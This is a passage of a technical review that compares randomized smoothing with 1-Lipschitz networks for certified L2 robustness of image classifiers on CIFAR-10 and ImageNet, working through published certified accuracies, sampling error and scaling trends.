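With σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 1.0 requires the base classifier to give the same label to a share of noisy copies so close to 100% that 100,000 samples can't establish it. With σ = 1.0, 84% is enough, but the images are much noisier and the base classifier gets more of them wrong. At a radius of 0.25, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 only lowers the required share from 84% to 60%, which is usually not worth the lost accuracy.

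Like Cohen and colleagues, Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *SPLITZ*, use the best noise level for each radius, in their case to compile scores from earlier papers. The clean accuracies that Hu and colleagues list for the diffusion method of Carlini and colleagues show what such a row hides. The classifier behind the scores at 0.25 and 0.5 has a clean accuracy of 91.2%, the one at 0.75 has 87.3% and the one at 1.0 has 81.5%. A user who deploys one of these classifiers gets only part of the row. (The dual smoothing of Sun and colleagues, which picks σ for each image, tries to get closer to the combined curve with a single system.)

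A Lipschitz network has no σ, and its curve of certified accuracy against radius depends largely on two settings in the loss, the offset (subtracted from the correct class's score) and the temperature. Prach and Lampert varied the offset in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) and scaled the temperature with it. A small offset gave high clean accuracy but weaker certificates at larger radii, where a large offset gave the best certified accuracy at the time.

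Lai and colleagues use an offset of 2, which corresponds to a radius of 1.41, although the largest radius they report is 108/255 (0.42). In their plot of training margins, no image exceeds 2.0, so the offset seems to steadily push margins higher rather than set a target that most images reach. They chose the offset and temperature by testing a small network on CIFAR-100 and kept them for almost everything else. They acknowledge that these values may not suit other networks and datasets, and that their results at 108/255 are less consistent.

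Changing only the loss can lower clean accuracy and raise certified accuracy, with larger gains at larger radii. Lai and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with their logit annealing loss in a small CIFAR-10 network with BRO layers. Clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.9%, while certified accuracy rose by 1.3 points at a radius of 36/255, 2.4 points at 72/255 and 3.4 points at 108/255.

The right loss settings also depend on how tight the Lipschitz bound is. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) describes a network with a tighter bound that was too inaccurate under the original settings. Dividing those settings by 10 made it more accurate. The same paper uses one CIFAR-10 architecture for accuracy and another for robustness.

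The AOL network has higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt at a radius of 108/255 because its accuracy falls more slowly as the radius grows. Between radius zero and 108/255, AOL loses only 23 percentage points, while a LipNeXt with 256 million parameters loses 42, falling from 85.0% to 43.3%. The two curves cross at a radius of about 0.32. LipNeXt is the better network for most purposes, although a comparison at 108/255 alone would favor AOL.

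### Two sets of radii

Papers on 1-Lipschitz networks usually report CIFAR-10 results at radii of 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, while papers on randomized smoothing usually use 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The two sets have no radius in common, so most published scores can't be compared directly.

One of the stronger smoothing entries is itself a hybrid. SPLITZ adds the noise after the network's first convolution instead of adding it to the image, and trains that first layer to have a small Lipschitz constant near each image. Suppose the smoothed remainder of the network tolerates any change of up to 0.6 in the first layer's output, and that layer shrinks changes by at least half within a distance of 1.2 from the image. A perturbation of up to 1.2 then changes the output by at most 0.6, so the certified radius is 1.2. In general the radius is

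the smaller of R/L and γ,

where R is the radius that smoothing certifies at the first layer's output, L is the layer's Lipschitz constant within a distance γ of the image, and the program searches for the best γ. The certificate is still statistical, since R comes from 100,000 noisy copies.

The gain depends on getting L below 1. Zhong and Tandon also list a smoothed network behind an orthogonal first layer, which preserves length and so has L = 1. It scored slightly higher than standard smoothing at radius 0.25 (63.3% vs. 61.0%) but lower at radius 1.0 (19.2% vs. 22.0%).

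The table lists the main results as certified accuracies in percent. A dash marks a radius outside the set used for that row. The smoothing rows use the best noise level for each radius. CHORD LiResNet, from the Cholesky paper of Hu and colleagues, is a LiResNet with Cholesky-orthogonal dense layers added near its end. It is the only entry with scores at both sets of radii.

| Method | Extra training images | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
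|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | none | – | 61.0 | – | – | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| SmoothAdv, Salman and colleagues | none | – | 67.4 | – | – | 57.6 | 47.8 | 38.3 |
| SmoothAdv, Salman and colleagues | real | – | 74.9 | – | – | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| Diffusion denoising, Carlini and colleagues | real | – | 79.3 | – | – | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| SPLITZ | none | – | 71.3 | – | – | 63.2 | 53.4 | 43.2 |
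| CHORD LiResNet | synthetic | 78.1 | 69.5 | 66.6 | 53.5 | 52.2 | 41.7 | 35.1 |
| AOL | none | 64.0 | – | 56.4 | 49.0 | – | – | – |
| SLL | none | 64.8 | – | 55.7 | 47.1 | – | – | – |
| BRONet | none | 70.6 | – | 57.2 | 42.5 | – | – | – |
| BRONet | synthetic | 78.3 | – | 67.4 | 54.5 | – | – | – |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | none | 71.2 | – | 59.2 | 45.9 | – | – | – |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | none | 73.2 | – | 58.8 | 43.3 | – | – | – |
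| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | synthetic | 81.7 | – | 68.6 | 55.8 | – | – | – |

The largest LipNeXt also has the highest clean accuracy of any Lipschitz network here, 92.7%.

Certified accuracy never rises with the radius, so a method's score at 0.5 is a lower bound on its score at any smaller radius. This makes some comparisons certain even without a common radius. The diffusion method certifies at least 65.5% of the test images at 0.42, where the best LipNeXt certifies 55.8%. SPLITZ, trained without extra images, certifies at least 63.2% at both 0.28 and 0.42. The best Lipschitz networks trained on the same data certify 59.2% and 49.0% at those radii, so smoothing leads by at least 4 and 14 points.

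It is less clear which method does better at the smallest radius, 0.14. The diffusion method's score there must lie between 79.3%, its score at 0.25, and 91.2%, its clean accuracy, and LipNeXt's 81.7% is within that range. Linear interpolation between the published points gives the diffusion method about 84% at 0.14, 78% at 0.28 and 70% at 0.42, which is roughly 3, 9 and 14 points higher than LipNeXt.

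The newest smoothing row in the table is from 2024, while LipNeXt is from 2026. The table leaves out newer smoothing methods, such as Hedayatnia and colleagues', so it may understate how well smoothing now performs.

### Which SLL figures to use

Papers report two different sets of certified accuracies for SLL X-Large, the network in the SLL row. Hu and colleagues (2023) reported 65.8%, 58.4% and 51.3% at the three Lipschitz radii. Lai and colleagues (2025) and the LipNeXt paper (2026) both report 64.8%, 55.7% and 47.1%. All three papers report a clean accuracy of 73.3%.

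The lower set is the safer choice. In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Hu and colleagues report that a fault in the public SLL code left the layer without its Lipschitz bound. After an exchange with SLL's authors, they corrected the fault for their own tests of SLL layers. They don't say that the 51.3%, which they list among results from other papers, came from corrected code. The later LipNeXt paper, which also has Kai Hu as first author, uses the lower figures.

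The differences between the two sets also look like the effect of a faulty bound. They grow from 1.0 point at the smallest radius to 4.2 points at the largest, about as expected if the first set overstated every radius by 15% to 20%. This is an inference, and a faulty bound doesn't explain why the two sets also differ in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 (46.5% and 47.8%). The later CIFAR-100 figures must come from a different network.

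SLL's ranking at 108/255 depends on which score is used. With 51.3%, it would rank first among the Lipschitz networks trained without synthetic data. With 47.1%, it falls behind AOL but stays ahead of both LipNeXt networks trained on the same images.

### The direct comparison by Hu and colleagues

Hu and colleagues say their Cholesky paper is the first to compare Lipschitz networks with smoothing at the same radii. The table below gives all their CIFAR-10 figures in percent, first the certified accuracy at each radius and then the clean accuracy of the classifier used at that radius. DRT trains an ensemble of networks for smoothing.

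| Method | Certified, 0.25 | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 0.75 | Certified, 1.0 | Clean, 0.25 | Clean, 0.5 | Clean, 0.75 | Clean, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 65.0 | 66.0 |
| SmoothAdv | 67.4 | 57.6 | 47.8 | 38.3 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| SmoothAdv with extra data | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 | 84.3 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 62.2 |
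| Consistency | 68.8 | 58.1 | 48.5 | 37.8 | 77.8 | 75.8 | 72.9 | 52.3 |
| MACER | 71.0 | 59.0 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| DRT | 70.4 | 60.2 | 50.5 | 39.8 | 81.5 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 56.1 |
| SmoothMix | 67.9 | 57.9 | 47.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 74.2 | 61.8 |
| Denoised smoothing, 2020 | 56.0 | 41.0 | 28.0 | 19.0 | 72.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 44.0 |
| Diffusion denoising | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 87.3 | 81.5 |
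| CHORD LiResNet | 69.5 | 52.2 | 41.7 | 35.1 | 87.0 | 74.3 | 70.0 | 68.1 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that their network outperforms several recent smoothing methods at some or all radii, which is correct but generously worded. The network outperforms only standard smoothing from 2019 and the first version of denoised smoothing from 2020 at all four radii. It outperforms Consistency, SmoothMix and SmoothAdv without extra data at radius 0.25, by 0.7 to 2.1 points, but does worse than them at the other three radii. MACER, DRT, diffusion denoising and SmoothAdv with extra data outperform it at all four.

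From the smallest radius to the largest, the best smoothing score leads by 9.8, 13.3, 10.2 and 4.7 points. The gap is widest at 0.5 and narrowest at 1.0, even though Lipschitz certificates are weak at large margins. At 1.0, the diffusion method is ahead by only 0.4 points.

In the comparison at radius 1.0, the Lipschitz network classifies 68.1% of unperturbed images correctly, more than any smoothing method except diffusion denoising. DRT certifies 4.7 percentage points more of the images at that radius, but its clean accuracy is 12 points lower. A user who expects few attacks could reasonably prefer the Lipschitz network to DRT.

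A deterministic network has only one clean accuracy, so the four different clean accuracies in the last row mean that Hu and colleagues used a different network for each radius. The first appears to be the network that scores 78.1%, 66.6% and 53.5% at the usual Lipschitz radii, since it has the same clean accuracy. If its certified accuracy kept falling linearly beyond 0.42, it would be about 46% at 0.5. The network they used at 0.5 certifies 52.2%, about 6 points more, but its clean accuracy is nearly 13 points lower.

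Later smoothing methods reverse CHORD LiResNet's wins over the stronger methods. SPLITZ beats it at every radius, by 1.8, 11.0, 11.7 and 8.1 points, without using synthetic images. Before Hu and colleagues published their comparison, the ensembles of Horváth and colleagues had already scored 70.6%, 60.4%, 52.4% and 38.8% at the four radii, according to Zhong and Tandon. The comparison omits these ensembles, which would have beaten the Lipschitz network at all four radii.

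Lipschitz networks have also improved since then. At a radius of 0.25, the largest LipNeXt certifies between 68.6% and 81.7%, and linear interpolation gives about 72%, close to SPLITZ. At 0.5, it certifies at most 55.8%. A LipNeXt trained for that radius might do better, as the CHORD networks did, but the published CIFAR-10 scores stop at 0.42.

CHORD LiResNet's shortfall at larger radii probably comes partly from a loose certificate. Under AutoAttack, it kept 82.3% accuracy at 36/255, 76.4% at 72/255 and 69.6% at 108/255, while its certified accuracy was 4, 10 and 16 points lower. Its true robust accuracy at 108/255 could therefore be close to the roughly 70% that the diffusion method seems to certify there. The diffusion method's true robust accuracy could also exceed its certified accuracy, so these scores do not show which classifier is more robust.

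Hu and colleagues also claim that their network's certified accuracy exceeds the accuracy of earlier Lipschitz networks under attack. On CIFAR-10, this is true at the two smaller radii but not at 108/255, where SLL's accuracy under attack is 60.2% and CHORD LiResNet's certified accuracy is 53.5%.

### Training images on each side

The strongest results for both approaches used images beyond the CIFAR-10 training set, but from different sources. For randomized smoothing, SmoothAdv's better result used other real photographs, and Zhong and Tandon mark the diffusion method as also using other datasets. The Lipschitz networks used images generated by a diffusion model that Hu and colleagues had trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set.

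The synthetic set still depends partly on outside data. Diffusion models sometimes produce images that don't match the requested class, so Hu and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to score every generated image by the probability of its intended label, and discarded the lowest-scoring 20%. The classifier was a large ResNeXt already trained on 940 million images, and they retrained only its last layer. BRONet and LipNeXt use the resulting set of about four million CIFAR-10 images.

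The filter had little effect on CIFAR-10, raising certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 0.3 points with an older image generator and by 0.4 points with a newer one. On CIFAR-100, where mismatched labels are more common, it added 1.1 and 1.2 points.

The synthetic images themselves matter far more. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255 for CHORD LiResNet trained on real images mixed in different proportions with filtered images from the newer generator.

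| Real to synthetic images in each batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 1 to 1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 1 to 2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Synthetic only | 75.4% | 47.6% |

Without synthetic data, the CHORD network scores 69.2% at radius 0.14, so it can score at most 69.2% at the larger radius of 0.25. At 0.25, MACER scores 71.0% and DRT scores 70.4%, both without other datasets. The 69.5% in the direct comparison is lower than both, and it depended on millions of generated images.

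Synthetic data helps Lipschitz networks more at larger radii. It raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt by 6.0 points at 36/255, 9.2 at 72/255 and 11.6 at 108/255. For BRONet the gains were 7.7, 10.2 and 12.0 points. SmoothAdv's gain from its real images instead shrank with the radius, from 7.5 points at 0.25 to 1.3 at 1.0. The two kinds of data and the ranges of radii differ, so these results don't show that the methods respond differently to the same images. They do mean that leaving out synthetic data lowers a Lipschitz network's certified accuracy most at the radii where smoothing is already ahead.

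Researchers disagree about why the synthetic images help. In the Cholesky paper, Hu and colleagues suggest that generated images are easier on average, so a network with too little capacity wastes less of it on outliers and images near class boundaries. The LipNeXt results instead suggest a shortage of data. Without synthetic images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 but lowered it by 0.4 points at 72/255 and 2.6 points at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to robust overfitting on a small dataset. With synthetic images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy at every radius. The losses without synthetic images could also reflect a shift towards clean accuracy, which rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but a network that only lacked capacity should have gained from the extra width.

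The diffusion method also benefits from pretraining on real photographs and from fine-tuning. Zhong and Tandon report that it scored 76.7%, 63.0%, 45.3% and 32.1% before its classifier was fine-tuned, 2.5 to 3.4 points below the scores in the tables above. None of the smoothing scores comes from a classifier trained on the four million synthetic images used to train the Lipschitz networks. Training one on those images would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the training data.

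## Whether Lipschitz networks have caught up on ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, smoothing leads the best Lipschitz network by perhaps 3 points at the smallest radius and about 14 at radius 0.42. On ImageNet the lead is much larger. LipNeXt certifies more ImageNet images than any other Lipschitz network, but smoothing had already certified more than LipNeXt in 2019.

### The record among Lipschitz networks

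As far as Hu and colleagues knew, their LiResNet was the first network with deterministic certificates on ImageNet. They explain that orthogonal layers such as Cayley, BCOP and SOC did not easily fit into memory with 224 × 224 pixel images. LiResNet avoided this by measuring and penalising the Lipschitz constants of ordinary convolutions. They trained it for 400 epochs on eight A100 GPUs, and it certified 35.0% of the 50,000 validation images at radius 36/255.

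The table shows progress since then at the same radius. All rows except the first come from the LipNeXt paper's tables. That paper calls CHORD LiResNet "LiResNet++" and lists the original LiResNet with 51 million parameters instead of 86 million.

| Network | Year | Parameters | Synthetic data | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 2023 | 86 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% |
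| CHORD LiResNet | 2023 | 83 million | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt beats earlier work by 3 points. That is about right for CHORD LiResNet and for BRONet trained without synthetic data (3.6 points). But LipNeXt beats BRONet trained with synthetic data by only 0.5 points, and it has 23 times as many parameters.

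LipNeXt's progress is clearer at radius 1, where LiResNet certifies 14.2% of images with a clean accuracy of 18.8%. The larger LipNeXt certifies 22.4% with a clean accuracy of 41.0%, and the smaller one certifies 21.1% with a clean accuracy of 40.2%.

Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius, so these are not the networks in the table. The training radius rose to at most 1.5 times the test radius. A user therefore has to choose between a network with 57.0% clean accuracy and one with 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.

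### Smoothing at the same radii

The LipNeXt tables contain no smoothing results, and an appendix discusses smoothing only to criticise its failure probability and computing time. The paper's state-of-the-art claim therefore covers only Lipschitz networks. Hu and colleagues were more direct in the LiResNet paper, where they conceded that smoothing has higher reported certified accuracy on ImageNet at the same radius.

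In their 2019 conference abstract, Cohen and colleagues report 59% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 57/255, using randomized smoothing. The later version of the abstract gives 49% at a radius of 0.5. They also report 37% at radius 1, where LipNeXt, a 1-Lipschitz network published seven years later, is 15 points lower.

Hedayatnia and colleagues, whose results are among the newest, train the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes. The table shows their certified accuracies on ImageNet next to those they got when they ran Carlini and colleagues' diffusion method themselves.

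| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoising, classifier unchanged | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 23% | 13% |
| Diffusion denoising, classifier fine-tuned | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 38% | 29% |

The first row understates what the diffusion method can do. Carlini and colleagues reported 71% at radius 0.5 without fine-tuning, using a classifier with 305 million parameters, whereas Hedayatnia and colleagues used one with 87 million. The improvement over earlier diffusion denoising at 0.5 may therefore be 3 points instead of the 6 in the table. (Lin and colleagues also claim to beat standard smoothing on ImageNet, but their radii are estimates, so their scores don't belong in this table.)

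At radius 1, the smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 64%, against 22.4% for LipNeXt. It certifies more images even at radius 3.0 than LipNeXt does at 1.0. The table has no smoothing score at 36/255, but certified accuracy never rises with the radius, so the score there must be at least 74%, against 41.2% for LipNeXt. The 2019 classifier also beats LipNeXt at 36/255, with at least 49%.

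Choosing the best noise level for each radius makes little difference here. The last row lists the same clean accuracy, 79%, at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, so those scores apparently come from one classifier with σ = 0.5.

A loose Lipschitz certificate can't be the main reason for the gap either, because LipNeXt gets too many unperturbed images wrong. Even if it could certify every image it classifies correctly, it would reach 57.0% at radius 36/255 and 41.0% at radius 1, still far below 74% and 64%.

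As of October 2026, there appears to be no published claim that a Lipschitz network matches smoothing on ImageNet, although such a claim would be easy to miss. The closest is a remark by Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of related work, that smoothing and Lipschitz networks "currently achieve state-of-the-art performance" against L2 perturbations. They do not base it on an ImageNet comparison of the two.

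### Errors from small test sets

Smoothing is so slow that most papers test it on a small part of the validation set. If a method certifies a share p of n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 50% on 500 images has a 95% margin of error of 4.4 points in either direction. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a subset of this size. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* uses 250 images, each from a different class, so its test omits three quarters of the ImageNet classes. Hedayatnia and colleagues use only 100 images.

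| Test images | Margin of error at a score of 50% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points |
| 250 | 6.2 points |
| 500 | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 50,000 | 0.4 points |

The 64% that Hedayatnia and colleagues report at radius 1 could therefore be anywhere from about 55% to 73%, and even 55% is more than twice LipNeXt's score. The 37% from 2019 also beats LipNeXt by more than its margin of error, which is about 4 points if the result comes from the usual 500 images.

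Comparisons between smoothing methods are much less secure. At radius 0.5, Hedayatnia and colleagues beat the fine-tuned diffusion method by 74% to 68%, a difference of six images out of 100. Suppose both methods were tested on the same images. The published scores don't show how many the new method gained and how many it lost relative to the other. If it gained six and lost none, two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about 3% of the time. If it gained twelve and lost six, the figure would be about 24%.

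The half-point lead of LipNeXt over BRONet is also close to the margin of error, even on 50,000 images.

### High-resolution images

One possible explanation for the gap is that high-resolution images stay recognisable under more noise. Averaging each 7 × 7 block of pixels shrinks a 224 × 224 image to 32 × 32 and reduces noise with σ = 0.5 to about σ = 0.07. CIFAR-10 images are already 32 × 32, so at that resolution they carry the full σ = 0.5.

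However, a Lipschitz network can benefit from resolution in the same way. Instead of averaging the 49 values in a block, add them up and divide by 7. This linear map has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its output u is the shrunken image multiplied by 7. If g is a 1-Lipschitz network for 32 × 32 images, then

7 · g(u/7)

is also 1-Lipschitz. It gives every image the same label as g does, with a margin seven times as large. A network that certifies a radius of 36/255 on the shrunken images therefore yields one that certifies 0.99 on the originals.

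This suggests that it is fairer to compare radius 1 on ImageNet with radius 36/255 on CIFAR-10. Without synthetic data, LipNeXt certifies 73.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 44.1% of CIFAR-100 images at 36/255, and 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1. Its certified accuracy is about 51 points lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

Smoothing loses far less certified accuracy between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues certifies 69.6% at radius 0.25 and has a clean accuracy of 75.2%, so its score at radius 36/255 must be between the two. Their ImageNet score at radius 1 is 64%, which is 6 to 11 points lower, subject to sampling error.

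Resolution therefore explains why smoothing can certify large radii on ImageNet, but not why Lipschitz networks fall so far behind there. However, Hedayatnia and colleagues used a small ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a much stronger pretrained model on ImageNet, so the comparison between the datasets also reflects the difference in models.

### Pretrained models

That stronger model was BEiT-v2, a vision transformer. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* uses a large version of the earlier BEiT, which classifies 88.6% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Smoothing can either put a denoiser in front of such a model and leave the model unchanged, or fine-tune it. The noise then lowers accuracy somewhat, but from a starting point more than 30 points above LipNeXt's 57.0%.

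A Lipschitz network can't start from these weights, because BEiT relies on attention, which has no useful Lipschitz bound. The networks in the Lipschitz table learned from ImageNet's training images, and two of them also used synthetic images. Hu and colleagues leave it to future work to train LipNeXt on large collections of images and captions.

Pretraining still can't explain the whole gap. The 2019 classifier of Cohen and colleagues, a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters, learned from noisy ImageNet images without a denoiser or a pretrained model. It certified 37% at radius 1. So about 15 of the 42 points by which smoothing now leads LipNeXt at this radius predate the use of pretrained models for smoothing. The other 27 came later, from better training methods, denoisers and pretraining.

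Part of smoothing's lead might come from a tighter certificate, since smoothing with enough noisy copies gave a stronger certificate than the Lipschitz bound on the segmentation network of Massena and colleagues. Applying both certificates to LipNeXt would show whether the same happens on ImageNet.

### A thousand classes

As the number of classes grows, certified accuracy falls faster than the accuracy of a network trained without a robustness objective. Hu and colleagues put the ImageNet classes in random order and trained LiResNets on the first 100, the first 200 and so on up to 1,000, with a target radius of 1. They also trained the same architecture without a robustness objective. Between 100 and 1,000 classes, this ordinary network lost about 10 points of clean accuracy, while the robust one lost about 30 points each of clean and certified accuracy.

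LipNeXt has the same problem. With one billion parameters, it certifies 30.0% of images at radius 1 on a random subset of 400 classes and 21.1% on all 1,000. Most of this drop comes from lower clean accuracy, which falls from 51.7% to 40.2%. The share of correct predictions that it can certify falls less, from 58% to 52%. If that share had stayed at 58%, certified accuracy would still have dropped to about 23%.

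Hu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from having to keep all regions with different labels twice the radius apart. The class scores have enough room for this. To certify a radius r, a 1-Lipschitz network has to place the score vectors of different classes at least 2r apart. Ten points that are all 2r apart fit into a ball of radius 1.34r, and a thousand fit into one of radius 1.41r, because each new class adds a dimension.

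The trouble more likely comes from the images. As the number of classes grows, more of them look alike. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, and the details that distinguish two similar breeds may amount to a small L2 distance. A 1-Lipschitz network, unlike an ordinary one, can't amplify those details.

ImageNet's labels also make certification harder. Hu and colleagues point out that some labels are wrong, and that many images show several objects although only one label counts as correct. If a photograph of a desk shows a keyboard and a mouse equally clearly, an ordinary network can classify it correctly by scoring the right label slightly higher, but certification requires a clear margin between the two. Hu and colleagues mention robust top-k accuracy, which accepts several answers, as a possible alternative objective.

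Smoothed classifiers face the same classes and labels, so these difficulties explain the gap only if they hurt Lipschitz networks more. The number of classes may matter less when the prediction is a vote. The full formula for the smoothed radius needs a bound on the vote share of every rival class, which normally means splitting the failure probability among all the classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* reduces the effective number of classes on ImageNet to between three and five, possibly because the noisy votes for an image go to only a few candidates. But training smoothed classifiers on 100, 200 and more classes, as in the LiResNet experiment, would provide much better evidence.

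### Whether larger networks will close the gap

Hu and colleagues conclude from their scaling tests that Lipschitz certification can follow the trend towards larger models. They trained LipNeXt at different widths (the number of channels) and depths on the 400-class subset, with a test radius of 1. In the table, each step within a group doubles the number of parameters.

| Layers | Width | Parameters (approximate) | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1.0 |
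|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 32 | 1,456 | 128 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 32 | 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 32 | 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 8 | 2,048 | 64 million | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 128 million | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 32 | 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 64 | 2,048 | 512 million | 47.0% | 26.9% |
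| 128 | 2,048 | 1 billion | 47.5% | 26.8% |

(The clean accuracy of the 8-layer network looks like a misprint. It would mean that this network certifies 73% of its correct predictions, while all the others certify between 56% and 58%.)

Widening the network adds between 1.6 and 2.0 points for each doubling of the parameters, with no sign of levelling off. This is progress, since earlier Lipschitz networks stopped improving at much smaller sizes. Adding depth helps at first, but the gains shrink from 2.3 points to 1.5 and then 0.7, and going from 64 to 128 layers adds nothing.

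In a third test, Hu and colleagues kept the network at one billion parameters and varied the number of layers. Certified accuracy was 28.6% with 8 layers, 30.0% with 32, 29.6% with 64 and 28.9% with 128. The 400 classes have only 20,000 validation images, so the 64-layer network may be as good as the 32-layer one.

Widening the network raises certified accuracy steadily, but far too slowly to catch up with smoothing. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255. At 1.3 points per doubling, LipNeXt would need eleven more doublings, or about 4 trillion parameters, to reach the 37% that smoothing achieved in 2019. At the 1.8 points per doubling measured on 400 classes, it would need eight, or about 500 billion parameters. Reaching 64% would take more than twenty doublings at either rate.

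Training time grows with the network. With two billion parameters, an epoch took 17.8 minutes on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, twice as long as with one billion. At that rate, after eleven more doublings in size, an epoch on the same machine would take about 25 days.

These extrapolations assume that only the network's size changes, but more data could make the curve steeper. Synthetic images raised BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet by 3.1 points at 36/255, more than three times LipNeXt's gain from its last doubling in size. Hu and colleagues did not try synthetic images on ImageNet in 2023 because earlier work on adversarial training had found diminishing returns there, but BRONet's result suggests the images were worth trying. The LipNeXt networks in the ImageNet table were trained without synthetic images, so a LipNeXt trained with them would probably set a new record among Lipschitz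 networks.

Even if synthetic images added a few points, most of the gap would remain. A larger improvement would probably have to come from pretraining on far more real photographs, as BEiT's did. LipNeXt is the first Lipschitz network for which this looks practical, because it trains at low precision and keeps improving as it gets wider. Nobody knows yet whether a 1-Lipschitz network gains as much from such pretraining as an ordinary network does.
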